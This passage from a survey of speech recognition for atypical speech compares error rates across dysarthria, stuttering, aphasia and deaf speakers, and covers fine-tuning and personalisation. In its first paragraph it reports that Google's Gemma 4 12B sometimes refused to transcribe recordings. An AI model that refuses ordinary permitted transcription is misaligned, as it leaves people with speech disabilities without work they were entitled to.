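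Model size had little effect on accuracy, explaining about 2% of the variation in error rates across the systems. Qwen3-ASR, which has 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), did slightly better than Qwen3-Omni, which has 30 billion. Google's Gemma 4 12B had one of the highest error rates, 41.2%, partly because it sometimes refused to transcribe.

The pathologists' ratings are more informative than the diagnoses. Moure and colleagues averaged each recording's ratings and rounded to the nearest whole number.

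| Average severity | Recordings | Qwen3-ASR, WER (%) | Qwen3-ASR, SemScore | Whisper large-v3, WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,519 | 4.4 | 87.9 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 7,111 | 11.3 | 75.0 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 1,436 | 35.7 | 49.2 | 36.2 |
| 4 | 142 | 47.7 | 40.6 | 48.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 73.6 | 40.7 | 80.5 |

At level 1, Qwen3-ASR's error rate is about the same as the 5.0% it had for speakers of general American English on Beck and colleagues' call-centre recordings. The rate triples between levels 2 and 3. Because 86% of the recordings are at level 1 or 2, the 13.4% average is a poor estimate of the error rate for a speaker at level 3. The figure for level 5 is based on ten recordings.

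Differences in severity probably explain much of the gap between conditions. *Automated analysis of spoken language differentiates multiple system atrophy from Parkinson's disease* reports a word error rate of 37.9% for people with multiple system atrophy, who had more severe dysarthria, and below 15% both for people with Parkinson's disease and for healthy speakers. But severity ratings do not explain the whole gap. Moure and colleagues found that, above severity level 2, errors increased most steeply for people with cerebral palsy or Down syndrome.

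### Commercial services on TORGO

Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial services in September 2025. Four were conventional recognisers and four were multimodal models, which accept sound as well as written instructions. The companies have since updated or replaced some of the versions tested. The table shows the word error rate in per cent at each severity level when the services were given no special instructions.

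| Service (September 2025) | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssemblyAI | 1.7 | 18.2 | 51.8 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.6 | 17.7 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 17.9 | 60.1 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Medical | 3.1 | 23.8 | 63.9 |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.8 | 21.8 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.3 | 22.5 | 65.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.4 | 25.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6 | 31.6 | 68.8 |

For the two mild speakers, most services were as accurate as they are on ordinary read speech. For the four severe speakers, every service got more than half the words wrong. The two best services for these speakers were conventional recognisers, even though multimodal models contain more information about language, which could help them guess unclear words from context. Deepgram's medical version covers more clinical vocabulary, but this did not help it recognise patients' speech.

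Error rates varied widely among speakers with the same severity label. AssemblyAI's error rate was 10.5% for one of the two moderate speakers and 27.5% for the other. Averaged over all eight services, the rates for the severe speakers ranged from 49.3% to 77.5%.

Errors also cluster in certain sentences. The eight services had an average error rate of about 22% on moderate speech, where a typical sentence has seven words. If errors fell on words at random, about 16% of the sentences would be free of them, but 43% were. Moderate speech, like severe speech, therefore produces a mix of usable and unusable transcriptions. For mild speech, 87% of the sentences were transcribed perfectly.

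### Describing the speaker to the system

Multimodal models accept written instructions, so a user could tell them about a disability before speaking. Moure and colleagues tried this with ten models. One set of instructions named the diagnosis and described its usual effect on speech. A longer set added the pathologists' ratings of the recording, such as "Imprecise consonants: 4/7".

None of the models improved meaningfully at transcription. For Audio Flamingo 3, the clinical details added nothing to the gain from a plain instruction to transcribe. Several models got worse. To find out why, the researchers gave Voxtral Small different texts of about the same length:

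| Text supplied with the recording | Voxtral Small, WER (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 13.9 |
| Generic instructions for transcribing | 15.3 |
| Unrelated text | 17.0 |
| The speaker's clinical description | 18.9 |
| The description of someone with a different condition | 19.0 |

The correct description of a speaker's speech was no more useful than a description of someone else's. The model apparently did not relate the words "imprecise consonants" to the audio, and the extra text interfered with transcription.

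Instructions did help stop GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini from writing fluent text in languages other than English. Without instructions, GPT-4o did this for 38 of the 284 sentences by TORGO's severe speakers, and GPT-4o Mini did it for 54. When Alsayegh and Masood asked for a word-for-word English transcript, this happened at most 11 times. GPT-4o's error rate on severe speech fell from 60.1% to 52.9%, and a short instruction worked nearly as well as a long one. The Gemini models rarely switched languages and did not benefit from instructions. On moderate speech, the long instruction raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate from 22.5% to 27.1%.

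### Why the scores do not compare

The error rates of a single recogniser, Whisper large-v3, show how much depends on the recordings and the scoring:

| Recordings | Whisper large-v3, WER (%) |
|---|---|
| TORGO, mild | 1.6 |
| Speech Accessibility Project, rated recordings | 14.4 |
| TORGO, moderate | 17.7 |
| Speech Accessibility Project, competition test 1 | 21.1 |
| Speech Accessibility Project, competition test 2 | 22.8 |
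| TORGO, severe | 52.9 |

Even results on the three sets from the same project differ by more than eight points. The sets contain different speakers, and the researchers prepared and scored them differently. The competition excluded utterances whose wording occurred in the training data, and it gave long utterances more weight. Moure and colleagues gave every recording the same weight and used Whisper's normalisation code. They also split recordings longer than 30 seconds, the most Whisper can process at once, into shorter pieces.

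Moure and colleagues treat their recordings and the competition's as about equally hard, because unadapted Whisper has error rates of 14–18% on both. That range seems to combine results from large-v3 on one set and large-v2 on the other. With large-v3 on both, the competition's recordings look considerably harder, though differences in scoring may account for some of the gap.

Severity labels are not comparable across datasets either. TORGO's labels are relative to its own eight speakers, while the Speech Accessibility Project's ratings are one pathologist's judgement of each recording. An average of the project's ratings across many features includes some that hardly affect recognition, such as monotonous pitch. Ratings of intelligibility alone predicted Qwen3-ASR's errors better than the average did (correlations of 0.49 and 0.42). *CANDOR* (2026), which merges several sets of dysarthric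 recordings, reports that the sets differed in how they measured severity and even in how they counted speakers.

A system with a 13% error rate on one set of recordings is therefore not necessarily better than a system with 18% on another. Finding out which is better requires testing both on the same recordings with the same scoring.

### Consonants, speed, pauses and repetitions

Imprecise consonants are among the features that pathologists in the Speech Accessibility Project rate most often, according to *Beyond Intelligibility* (2026). To say "t", the tongue briefly closes off the air. If it does not quite reach the roof of the mouth, some air escapes and "tea" sounds more like "sea". Several words then fit the sound about equally well, and the recogniser tends to choose the one most common in its training text. This fits the errors on TORGO's severe speakers, 58–74% of which were substitutions,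 depending on the service.

Unusually fast and unusually slow speech both cause errors. Rushed speech, which is common in Parkinson's disease, runs words together, blurring the end of one into the start of the next. Very slow speech can open a gap in the middle of a word, making it look like two words. Stretching a sound does less harm by itself, as Toyin and colleagues found for stuttering, probably because a long "s" is still clearly an "s". Many speakers with dysarthria have both unusual speed and unclear consonants, and the published results do not separate the two effects.

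Tests such as those on TORGO give the recogniser the complete recording, so their error rates do not include cases where a live service cuts off a speaker who pauses. A live service commonly treats a short silence as the end of speech. If someone says "call", blocks for two seconds and then says "my sister", the service may already have acted on "call". Waiting longer would solve this but would slow the service for everybody else, and companies compete on how fast their assistants reply. People who pause a lot will probably have more trouble with a live service than their error rates suggest.

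Services can also discard speech because it is too quiet. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compares dictation systems on normal and whispered speech. All had error rates of 0.8–2.5% on normal speech, but four left out whispered words. In one set-up, a speech-detection program selected the parts of the recording sent to Whisper. The error rate rose from 1.0% on normal speech to 42.9% on whispers, and missing words accounted for 39.1 points of that. Another version, RT Whisper, had an error rate of 2.1% on whispers, so a recogniser can transcribe quiet speech if it receives the sound.

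The test was not about disability, but people with Parkinson's disease often speak in a breathy voice or a near whisper. On TORGO, Deepgram's two services returned 14 blank transcripts, all for speakers with severe dysarthria. A speech detector may have caused the blanks.

Repetitions cause recognition errors because a fragment of a word can sound like another word. In the interviews used by Toyin and colleagues, one speaker said "just kind of bur bureaucratic stuff". NVIDIA's Canary, the best system at producing the intended words, wrote "just kind of your bureaucratic self". It replaced the fragment "bur" with "your" and "stuff" with "self", perhaps because "self" fits better after "your".

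### Stuttering

Sridhar and Wu (2025) found in *J-j-j-just Stutter* that Whisper makes nearly twice as many errors on stuttered speech as on fluent speech from the same podcasts. The researchers, who both stutter, used 2,621 three-second clips from podcasts with people who stutter, including 542 clips of fluent speech. Sridhar transcribed each clip twice, once verbatim and once without the disfluencies, and corrected the existing stuttering labels on about a quarter of the clips. The original annotators had often confused stutters with pauses for thought.

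Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 23% on fluent clips and about 42% on stuttered ones, regardless of which transcript was the reference. The 23% is unusually high because the clips were three seconds long, which gave the model almost no context, so the ratio between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone. Repeated sounds, as in "j-j-j-just", were the hardest to transcribe.

Stuttering also made Whisper invent text. To find these cases, Sridhar and Wu ran Whisper twice on each clip, flagged clips where the two transcripts differed a lot or the first had many extra words, and checked the flagged transcripts by hand. The table shows the percentage of clips with invented text.

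| Type of clip | Whisper large-v2 | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Stuttered | 14 | 2.9 |
| Stuttered, with repeated sounds | 22.6 | 6.9 |

The true rates may be somewhat higher, since this method misses short invented phrases that are the same in both runs. The newer version usually adds only a word or two to finish a sentence, while the older one could add "thank you" or a request to subscribe to a video channel. The newer version still invents some offensive text. It transcribed "earth", spoken with a repeated sound, as "oink oink oink oink oink oink", and "hummin" as "handguns".

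Large-v3 also tends to remove some repeated words, which large-v2 often kept. Removing them suits dictation, but not people who want a transcript to show how they speak.

### Aphasia

In a 2025 comparison by Kollapally and Akers, the best of four recognisers had a median error rate of about 21% on the speech of people with aphasia, according to *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026). *AphaVoice* (2026) cites earlier error rates of 20–60%, with an average of 38%, and *Exploring the Effectiveness of Technology‐Based Interventions in Aphasia Rehabilitation*, a review, gives about 37% for one earlier system on continuous speech. The tests used different recordings, so the drop to 21% may overstate the progress.

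All four recognisers in the 2025 comparison produced too few verbs. Difficulty with verbs is a symptom of some kinds of aphasia, so clinicians who use automatic transcripts to assess patients could overestimate the severity of a patient's language problem.

Koenecke and colleagues reported in 2024 that Whisper also hallucinates more on aphasic speech than on the speech of people without aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts in their study contained entire invented phrases or sentences, and these were more common in recordings with a larger share of silence. People with aphasia often pause for a long time to find a word. During these pauses, the decoder has almost no sound to transcribe, but it can still generate likely next words.

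Koenecke and colleagues also sorted the hallucinations by the harm they could do. Some added violence, some contained false claims about people, and others imitated an authority, such as a video presenter thanking viewers. In a medical record, one invented sentence about a patient could do more damage than many misspelled words. Sridhar and Wu's results suggest that newer versions of Whisper hallucinate much less, but their three-second clips are too short to contain the long silences typical of aphasia.

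### Deaf speakers

Researchers at Gallaudet University, a university for deaf students, found that Alexa understood deaf people better than they had expected (DeVries, Okosi and colleagues, 2026, *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants*). Twenty deaf, deaf-blind or hard-of-hearing people asked an Amazon Echo Show to do ten set tasks, such as changing the colour of a lamp. They could repeat a command as often as they wanted.

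An average error rate would describe almost none of the 20 people. Ten had no recognition errors, eight had error rates between 0.6% and 31%, and two had 100%, often because the device did not react to its wake word.

The results are probably better than they would be for deaf people in general, because the participants used speech in everyday life or wanted to use it with voice assistants, most wore hearing aids or had cochlear implants, and half were 26 or younger. Set commands are also easier to recognize than free dictation, because an assistant expects a limited range of requests. Still, the experiment shows that speech recognition does not always fail for deaf speakers.

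### Use in daily life

Nine participants in the Gallaudet experiment said they had a voice assistant at home, but only one used it two or three times a week, and three used it about once a month. Of the seven who spoke to theirs, one said it always understood them, two said it did more than half the time, and two said it did less than half the time.

Some participants had never tried voice-activated devices because they assumed the devices would not work. One who had always resisted them said afterwards, "I was impressed with how much the device understood me." Another planned to test a device they already had at home. A third had grown up speaking and had worked in government with hearing colleagues who understood them, but Alexa did not recognise their voice.

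In another part of the experiment, a researcher in a separate room watched the participants on video and repeated their commands to Alexa in clearer speech. The researcher's role simulated commercial software that does the same job but needs hours of training. The researcher did not understand everybody either, and the delay left some participants unsure whether to repeat the command. On a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100, having the researcher repeat commands scored 62.5, direct speech 59.6 and a touchscreen with suggested commands 63.5. The differences were not statistically significant. People with higher error rates tended to rate direct speech lower.

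Several participants also wanted a hands-free method for cooking or driving, but some did not want to depend on their voice, and most were interested in a device that recognises sign language. Speed matters too, especially for someone who needs software to speak for them in a conversation. In Alsayegh and Masood's test, the median time for one sentence ranged from 1.6 seconds with GPT-4o Mini to 13.1 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Pro. People usually answer each other within half a second.

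## How training on atypical speech lowers error rates

A recogniser that gets half of a person's words wrong was usually trained on very little speech like theirs. Developers can fine-tune it on more of that speech in two ways. Speaker-independent fine-tuning uses recordings from many people with speech disabilities to produce a single model that new users can use without recording anything. Personalisation uses recordings from one person to produce a model for that person alone.

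The training step is the same in both cases. For each recording, the program calculates the probability that the model assigns to the correct transcript. It then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to raise that probability. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the existing weights alone and adds a small correction to them. For a block of weights W, the corrected block is

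W′ = W + B × A

where B and A are two thin tables of new numbers, the only ones that training changes. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, B might have 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A the reverse. Training then adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. This takes less computing and makes it harder for the model to memorise a small set of recordings, but it also limits how far the model can move from ordinary speech.

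### The 2025 competition

For the Speech Accessibility Project's 2025 competition, which tested speaker-independent systems, Zheng and colleagues gave teams 290 hours of training speech from 369 people. Of the 22 teams that submitted valid systems, 12 had a lower word error rate (WER) than the unadapted Whisper baseline, and 17 had a better SemScore. The winner's WER was 8.11%, compared with 17.82% for the baseline, and the next four teams had WERs between 10.0% and 11.6%. Ten teams did not beat the baseline's WER, so good training data did not guarantee a lower error rate.

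The winning system helped people with ALS more evenly than people with Parkinson's disease. For speakers with ALS, the average error rate fell from 16.3% to 5.1%, and the standard deviation fell from 10.3 to 3.3 points. For speakers with Parkinson's disease, the average fell from 18.5% to 9.6%, but the standard deviation was still 14 points, so some of them must have had error rates far above the average.

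*Fine-tuning Parakeet-TDT for Dysarthric Speech Recognition in the Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Takahashi, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) describes the challenge's winning approach. Researchers on dysarthric speech commonly start from models trained on audio without transcripts, such as wav2vec 2.0. Takahashi and colleagues expected better results from a model that was already very accurate on ordinary speech, so they chose NVIDIA's Parakeet-TDT, which has 1.1 billion weights. Its decoder predicts each piece of text and how long it lasts.

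They cut long recordings into sentences using forced alignment, in which a program uses the transcript to find when the speaker said each word. They also used data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the recordings to the training data. Finally, they saved the model at several points during training and averaged each weight across the saved copies. Each copy fits some accidental features of the training data, and averaging cancels part of them. Unlike the vote among networks in Microsoft's parity systems, averaging produces a single model, which runs at the normal speed.

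Averaging alone gives a moderate gain. In *Robust fine-tuning of speech recognition models via model merging*, Ducorroy and Riad (2025) combined several Whisper models that they had fine-tuned separately. The combined model made 12% fewer errors than a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

Other leading teams adapted Whisper. The runner-up cut recordings into 15-second pieces and used self-training, in which a model learns partly from its own transcripts. *A Self-Training Approach for Whisper to Enhance Long Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind. *CBA-Whisper* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a variant of LoRA and rules to clean up stuttered repetitions and invented text.

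### LoRA and the speaker's diagnosis

Moure and colleagues halved the error rate of Voxtral Small with LoRA, from 13.9% to 6.7%. They divided 437 speakers into five groups and tested each group with a model trained on the other four, so no model was tested on a speaker it had trained on. Each run used only about 9,000 recordings and left the part of the model that processes sound unchanged. The same method lowered the error rate of a small Gemma model from 30.2% to 20.4%. The 6.7% cannot be compared directly with the competition winner's error rate because the test recordings were different.

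Before fine-tuning, giving these models a description of the speaker's condition helped no more than giving them a description of someone else's, possibly because their training had not included such descriptions. Moure and colleagues therefore fine-tuned another version of Voxtral Small on recordings accompanied by the diagnosis and the pathologists' ratings. Its error rate was 6.6% with the full description and 6.7% without it, not a significant difference.

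They then gave this version the description of a different speaker, with a different diagnosis and different ratings. They used an equivalence test, which Microsoft's parity claim lacked, to show that the right and wrong descriptions worked equally well, counting differences of up to half a percentage point as equivalent. For Voxtral Small, the difference was within this limit in every comparison. The small Gemma model did better with the right description, but only by about 0.4 points.

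Moure and colleagues report that descriptions lowered the error rate by 11.7 points on the hardest recordings, those where the version without descriptions had an error rate above 40%. But they selected these recordings by that version's errors, some of which were due to chance. Any second attempt would probably do better on these recordings, even with a useless description. The same reasoning would explain why descriptions slightly raised the error rate on easy recordings.

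### The 2026 competition

A second competition began in 2026. The Speech Accessibility Project (2026) announced in August that the competition was one of 16 selected for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One track ranks systems that transcribe finished recordings, and the other ranks live transcription by both speed and accuracy. The main measure is the character error rate (CER), which uses the same formula as WER but counts characters instead of words. Transcribing "sister" as "system" therefore counts as two errors in six characters rather than one wrong word.

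The speakers also differ. Only 13 of the 193 people in the hidden test sets have Parkinson's disease, whereas people with Parkinson's produced three quarters of the test speech in 2025. The 2026 results therefore can't be compared with the 8.11%.

One team has published its results on the first test set. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, fine-tuned the Parakeet model that the 2025 winner used on about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 people, and averaged several versions of it. Their system had a CER of 7.81%, compared with 15.26% for the organisers' baseline, and a word error rate of 11.69%, compared with 21.53%. Results on the second test set were not yet out in November 2026.

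The live systems were almost as accurate, with CERs of 7.96% to 8.07%, and ran on ordinary processors without a graphics card. In the later versions, the typical delay before the first stable word and the typical delay between the end of speech and the final text totaled about 0.9 seconds.

To see who benefits, Nguyen and colleagues grouped 124 new speakers by Whisper's error rate. They measured improvement against a different model, the unadapted Parakeet, because grouping speakers by that model's own errors would have biased the comparison. The table covers only sentences that did not appear in the training data.

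| Group, by Whisper's CER | Speakers | Parakeet, unadapted CER (%) | Parakeet, fine-tuned CER (%) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 37 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 20% |
| 5–15% | 38 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 27% |
| 15–30% | 23 | 17.0 | 10.9 | 36% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9 | 30.6 | 41% |

Fine-tuning removed the largest share of errors for the speakers who were hardest to recognise. Nearly a third of the characters in their transcripts were still wrong, and many of their sentences would therefore need a lot of correction.

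Training on incorrect transcripts can raise error rates, as happened with another model built for this competition, dys-asr's *parakeet-ctc-0.6b-sapc2*. Its documentation explains that the project's transcripts contained interview questions in square brackets, which participants had read on a screen but not spoken. The developers trained on these transcripts, and the model learned to write questions that nobody had spoken. On the competition's first test set, it had a WER of 32.1%, compared with 17.5% for the unadapted model.

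After the developers removed the questions and retrained the model, its WER on the 124 new speakers was 11.5%, down from 24.6% before fine-tuning. Individual rates ranged from 1.2% to 71.5%. More than half of the speakers had a rate below 10%, and 12 were above 30%.

Commercial services still vary widely. In July 2026 Xuedong Huang, who had announced human parity for Microsoft in 2016 and was now at Zoom, compared services on the project's recordings in *What the Speech Accessibility Project teaches us*. He reported a WER of 5.7% for Zoom's service and between 12.0% and 21.7% for seven services from other companies. AssemblyAI's Universal-3.5 Pro, a relative of the model that the company had placed in the "Human Parity Zone", had 13.3%. Zoom did not tune its service for this test, but Huang does not say whether the project's recordings were in its training data.

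### Familiar sentences

Participants in the Speech Accessibility Project read many of the same sentences, so a model can learn a sentence from one person and recognise it when another person reads it. Nguyen and colleagues measured this effect by holding back some recordings from 300 of the training speakers and comparing them with recordings from the 124 new speakers.

| Speaker | Sentence | Fine-tuned CER (%) | Unadapted CER (%) |
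|---|---|---|---|
| In training data | In training data | 1.5 | 13.9 |
| In training data | New | 5.0 | 9.3 |
| New | In training data | 2.6 | 16.2 |
| New | New | 6.4 | 9.9 |

Having a sentence in the training data lowered errors more than having its speaker there. The repeated sentences were not inherently easier, since the unadapted model did worse on them than on new ones. Part of the gap comes from length, because many of the repeated sentences are short commands. Among recordings of similar length, new sentences still had 1.7 times as many errors as repeated ones.

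Published error rates can underestimate errors in dictation, where people say new things all the time, if the test sentences also appear in the training data. The 2025 organisers avoided this problem by scoring only new sentences. The dys-asr model's 11.5% error rate comes from a test in which more than three quarters of the recordings contain sentences from Nguyen and colleagues' training data, and probably from the model's own. Moure and colleagues split their recordings by speaker, so familiar wording may also have contributed to their 6.7% error rate.

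### Accuracy on ordinary speech

Adding atypical speech to a large training collection does not seem to harm accuracy for other people. In *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech* (Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan, 2024), Google researchers added about 1,000 hours from Project Euphonia to about 100,000 hours of other recordings. The added data included none of the test speakers or test phrases. Errors fell by 33% on read phrases and by 26% on spontaneous conversation by 29 people with speech disabilities. The error rate on the "clean" LibriSpeech audiobooks stayed at 2.4%.

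The proportion of atypical speech in the training data matters. When training drew on the Euphonia recordings a hundred times as heavily as in the best setting, the error rate on the audiobooks rose to 2.6%. Even for people with mild speech disabilities, the error rate was 15.1%, up from 10.7% before the researchers added any atypical speech. *Speech Recognition With LLMs Adapted to Disordered Speech Using Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar pattern for a language model trained to transcribe speech. A mixture of 30% Euphonia and 70% LibriSpeech worked well on both kinds of speech, while training on either collection alone generalised very poorly.

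Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned only on the project's recordings, so their model may have lost some accuracy on ordinary speech, which the competition does not measure. This loss hardly matters for a personalised model unless several people share the device.

### Personalised models

Google's researchers showed in *Automatic Speech Recognition of Disordered Speech* (Green, MacDonald and colleagues, 2021) that personalisation could work for a wide range of speakers. In the study, 432 people each recorded at least 300 short phrases. The median word error rate was 4.6% with models personalised for each speaker and 31% with a speaker-independent model developed for typical speech. The most severely affected speakers gained the most, while noisy recordings and small training sets led to poor results even for some people with mild impairments.

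Training on a few minutes of a person's speech can make a recognizer accurate enough to be useful. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition Trained on Small Disordered Speech Datasets* (Tobin and Tomanek, 2021) reports results from personalized models for 195 people. With 18–20 minutes of training speech, 79% of them reached an error rate low enough for controlling devices at home, and with 3–4 minutes, 63% did. *On-Device Personalization of Automatic Speech Recognition Models for Disordered Speech* (Tomanek, Beaufays and colleagues, 2021) reports that the median rate of successful home commands rose from 40% to 81% after models were trained on the user's own device with 50 short utterances per person.

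These results mostly concern short phrases, which are much easier to recognise than free conversation. On a shared set of Euphonia test phrases, Google's large speaker-independent model had an error rate of 28.8% before fine-tuning on atypical speech and 17.5% afterwards. Models personalised with each speaker's own recordings did better, at 11.3%, although they were older and less than a tenth of the size. Tobin and colleagues personalised them by changing only the first five of the eight layers that process sound.

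### One speaker and 100 hours of speech

Huber, Kernahan and Waibel (2026), in *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*, followed one German speaker whose dysarthria results from a viral brain disease. The speaker read 92 hours of text, mostly fairy tales, at home and then used the adapted Whisper model in a phone app. The speaker could correct mistakes in the app's transcripts, which added another 8.8 hours of everyday speech.

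| Training speech from this speaker | WER on read test (%) | WER on everyday speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128.4 | 109.7 |
| 1.4 hours | 15.8 | 38.0 |
| 22.5 hours | 10.7 | 16.1 |
| All read speech (about 90 hours) | – | 7.8 |
| All speech, with corrections (98.6 hours) | 9.7 | – |

The everyday column has no figure for the last row because that model had trained on the test recordings. On read speech, most of the improvement came from the first 1.4 hours. Huber and colleagues consider 22.5 hours a good compromise, but training on the remaining recordings halved the error rate again on everyday speech, which is a reason to continue. The 7.8% may be somewhat too low, because the speaker made the reference transcripts by correcting the app's output and may have missed some mistakes.

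In Huber and colleagues' test on one speaker, LoRA, which trains a small correction to a model instead of all its weights, made 15% to 39% more errors than full fine-tuning with the same amount of speech. Wagner, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Personalized Fine-Tuning with Controllable Synthetic Speech from LLM-Generated Transcripts*, where a variant of LoRA made about a quarter fewer errors than full fine-tuning on the Speech Accessibility Project's recordings. Huber and colleagues suspect that their speaker's voice is too far from ordinary speech for a small correction. That would fit both results, since most speakers in the project are only mildly affected.

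The app can also read the transcript aloud. The speaker reported talking more often and more confidently because they could use the app if listeners did not understand.

### A few examples at the time of use

Someone who tires quickly cannot read fairy tales aloud for 90 hours to train a personal model. In *The Universal Personalizer*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to personalise a model with a handful of recordings and no training for the individual user. Their system, based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives several of the speaker's recordings with correct transcripts, followed by the recording to transcribe.

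The model was trained to use such examples. Half of its training items contained ten transcribed recordings of one person and an eleventh to transcribe. The other half contained only one recording to transcribe, so that the model would also work for people without transcribed examples. The table gives its results on Euphonia speakers who were not in the training data.

| Examples supplied | WER (%) |
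|---|---|
| None | 16.3 |
| 5 from another speaker | 18.8 |
| 5 from the same speaker | 11.3 |
| 10 from the same speaker | 10.2 |
| 19 from the same speaker | 9.5 |

The model did worse with examples from another person than with no examples, so it was adapting to the individual voice. Moure and colleagues' written descriptions had no such effect, apparently because a few recordings contain information about a voice that a rating such as "imprecise consonants: 4/7" does not.

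With ten examples per speaker, Agarwal and colleagues' system had an error rate of 5.3% on the first test set of the 2025 competition, compared with 5.97% for the winner. The comparison is uneven because the winner had no recordings of the test speakers. Without examples, the system's error rate was 7.5%. On the second test set, it was 9.5% even with examples, compared with 8.1% for the winner. The system also runs a large language model on every sentence, which takes more computing than running a conventional recogniser.

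The gain was much smaller for severely impaired speech. Compared with Google's speaker-independent model, training on 19 examples reduced the error rate from 7.3% to 4.2% for mild impairment and from 19.6% to 11.2% for moderate impairment, about 43% in both cases. For severe impairment, the rate fell only from 31.3% to 26.7%, or 15%. A few examples may not be enough for a very unusual voice. However, Green and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues found the largest gains among the most severely affected speakers, so severity does not always limit what adaptation can achieve.

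### The effort of recording

Reading aloud for hours is tiring when every sentence takes effort. The German speaker needed long breaks and could not have made the recordings without working from home. The Czech teenager in *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* called the reading sessions "a drag". The teenager speaks only 25 to 30 words a minute.

The researchers therefore replaced most of the reading with scripted conversations on topics the teenager liked. A language model wrote the dialogues, a synthetic voice played one character, and the teenager repeated the other character's lines during pauses. These sessions yielded 420 words on average, compared with 230 for reading. But the recogniser still did worse on spontaneous speech, with a CER of 64% on a spontaneous conversation and 43% on new scripted ones.

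Synthetic speech could reduce how much people have to record. For the Czech recogniser, the researchers made ordinary recordings sound more like the teenager by replacing the vibration of the voice with noise, slowing the speech to a quarter of its speed and inserting short silences. After training on this material, the model still had a CER of 77% on scripted conversations. The teenager's own recordings brought it down to 64%, and recordings made with the phone app to 43%. Leaving the simulated speech out of the full training raised errors by only about 6%.

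Wagner and colleagues fine-tuned a speech synthesiser to sound dysarthric and used it to generate speech from sentences written by a language model. Synthetic speech can help, but results vary with the speaker's condition and the synthesiser. Nguyen and colleagues halved the baseline's errors without it. So far, synthetic speech looks like a useful supplement to real recordings but a poor substitute for them.

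### When the voice changes

A personalised model can also become outdated. *An analysis of degenerating speech due to progressive dysarthria on ASR performance* (Tomanek, Seaver and colleagues, 2022) studied four people with ALS whose speech got worse while they were contributing to Project Euphonia. One person's speech impairment went from mild to profound in about a year. Personalised models trained on early recordings made more errors as the disease progressed.

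Two of the speakers had enough late recordings to test remedies. The researchers kept the number of training phrases fixed, at 400 for one speaker and 100 for the other, and tested on the latest stage of speech. Replacing half of the early phrases with late ones lowered the error rate by 14 to 32 percentage points for one speaker and by 10 to 15 for the other. Using only late phrases lowered it further, but recording more phrases early on did not help.

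People with ALS therefore need to make new recordings when speaking is hardest. Recording five or ten new examples for a system like Agarwal and colleagues' would be much easier than recording a hundred phrases, though the 2025 experiments did not follow anyone's speech over time. If a person can no longer record, a shared model may be the better choice. For one of the four speakers, a model fine-tuned on other people's atypical speech did slightly better than the outdated personal one.

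## How well human listeners understand atypical and accented speech

Matching human transcribers on the Switchboard calls meant getting about 19 words in 20 right. But listeners may get almost every word wrong when a speaker has severe dysarthria, so a recogniser can match them and still be useless.

### What strangers understand

Intelligibility is the share of a speaker's words that listeners identify correctly. *Cross-lingual Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Improved Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2022) explains how researchers measured it for UA-Speech, the collection of single words read by people with cerebral palsy. Five listeners with no experience of the speakers wrote down each word, and the researchers averaged the five percentages. Chowdary, Aravind and colleagues (2023), in *A Few-Shot Approach to Dysarthric Speech Intelligibility Level Classification Using Transformers*,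 list the results for 15 speakers:

| Intelligibility band | Scores of the speakers in it (% of words understood) |
|---|---|
| High (76–100%) | 86, 90, 93, 95, 95 |
| Mid (51–75%) | 58, 62, 62 |
| Low (26–50%) | 28, 29, 43 |
| Very low (0–25%) | 2, 6, 7, 17 |

The 15 speakers' average intelligibility is about 52%, but nine of them are either above 85% or below 20%. A recogniser would match these listeners if it got 5% of the words wrong for the two clearest speakers and 98% wrong for the least intelligible one. Single words are harder to understand than sentences because the listener has no context, so speakers in the middle bands would probably be easier to understand in conversation.

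Many deaf speakers are also hard for strangers to understand. *Feasibility of Using Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) used recordings from a collection of 650 deaf and hard-of-hearing people at a technical college in Rochester, New York. Each person read ten sentences, and a speech pathologist counted how many of 50 target words were understandable. About half scored below 40, a level at which listeners unused to deaf speech usually cannot understand the speaker. A stranger would probably have given lower scores than the pathologist, who was an experienced listener.

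### Listeners and machines on the same recordings

Mengistu and Rudzicz (2011), in *Comparing Humans and Automatic Speech Recognition Systems in Recognizing Dysarthric Speech*, tested 14 listeners on single words spoken by six people with dysarthria whom they did not know. The listeners identified about 80% of the words, compared with about 68% for recognisers adapted to each speaker. They chose from several words, which is much easier than writing down whatever they heard, so the 80% is not comparable with the UA-Speech scores.

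Ten years later, Green and colleagues reported the opposite for Google's personalised models, which transcribed the speakers' short phrases more accurately than expert transcribers did, with a median gain of 9% and a maximum of 80%. This is probably partly because the models were trained on far more of each person's speech than a hired transcriber usually hears.

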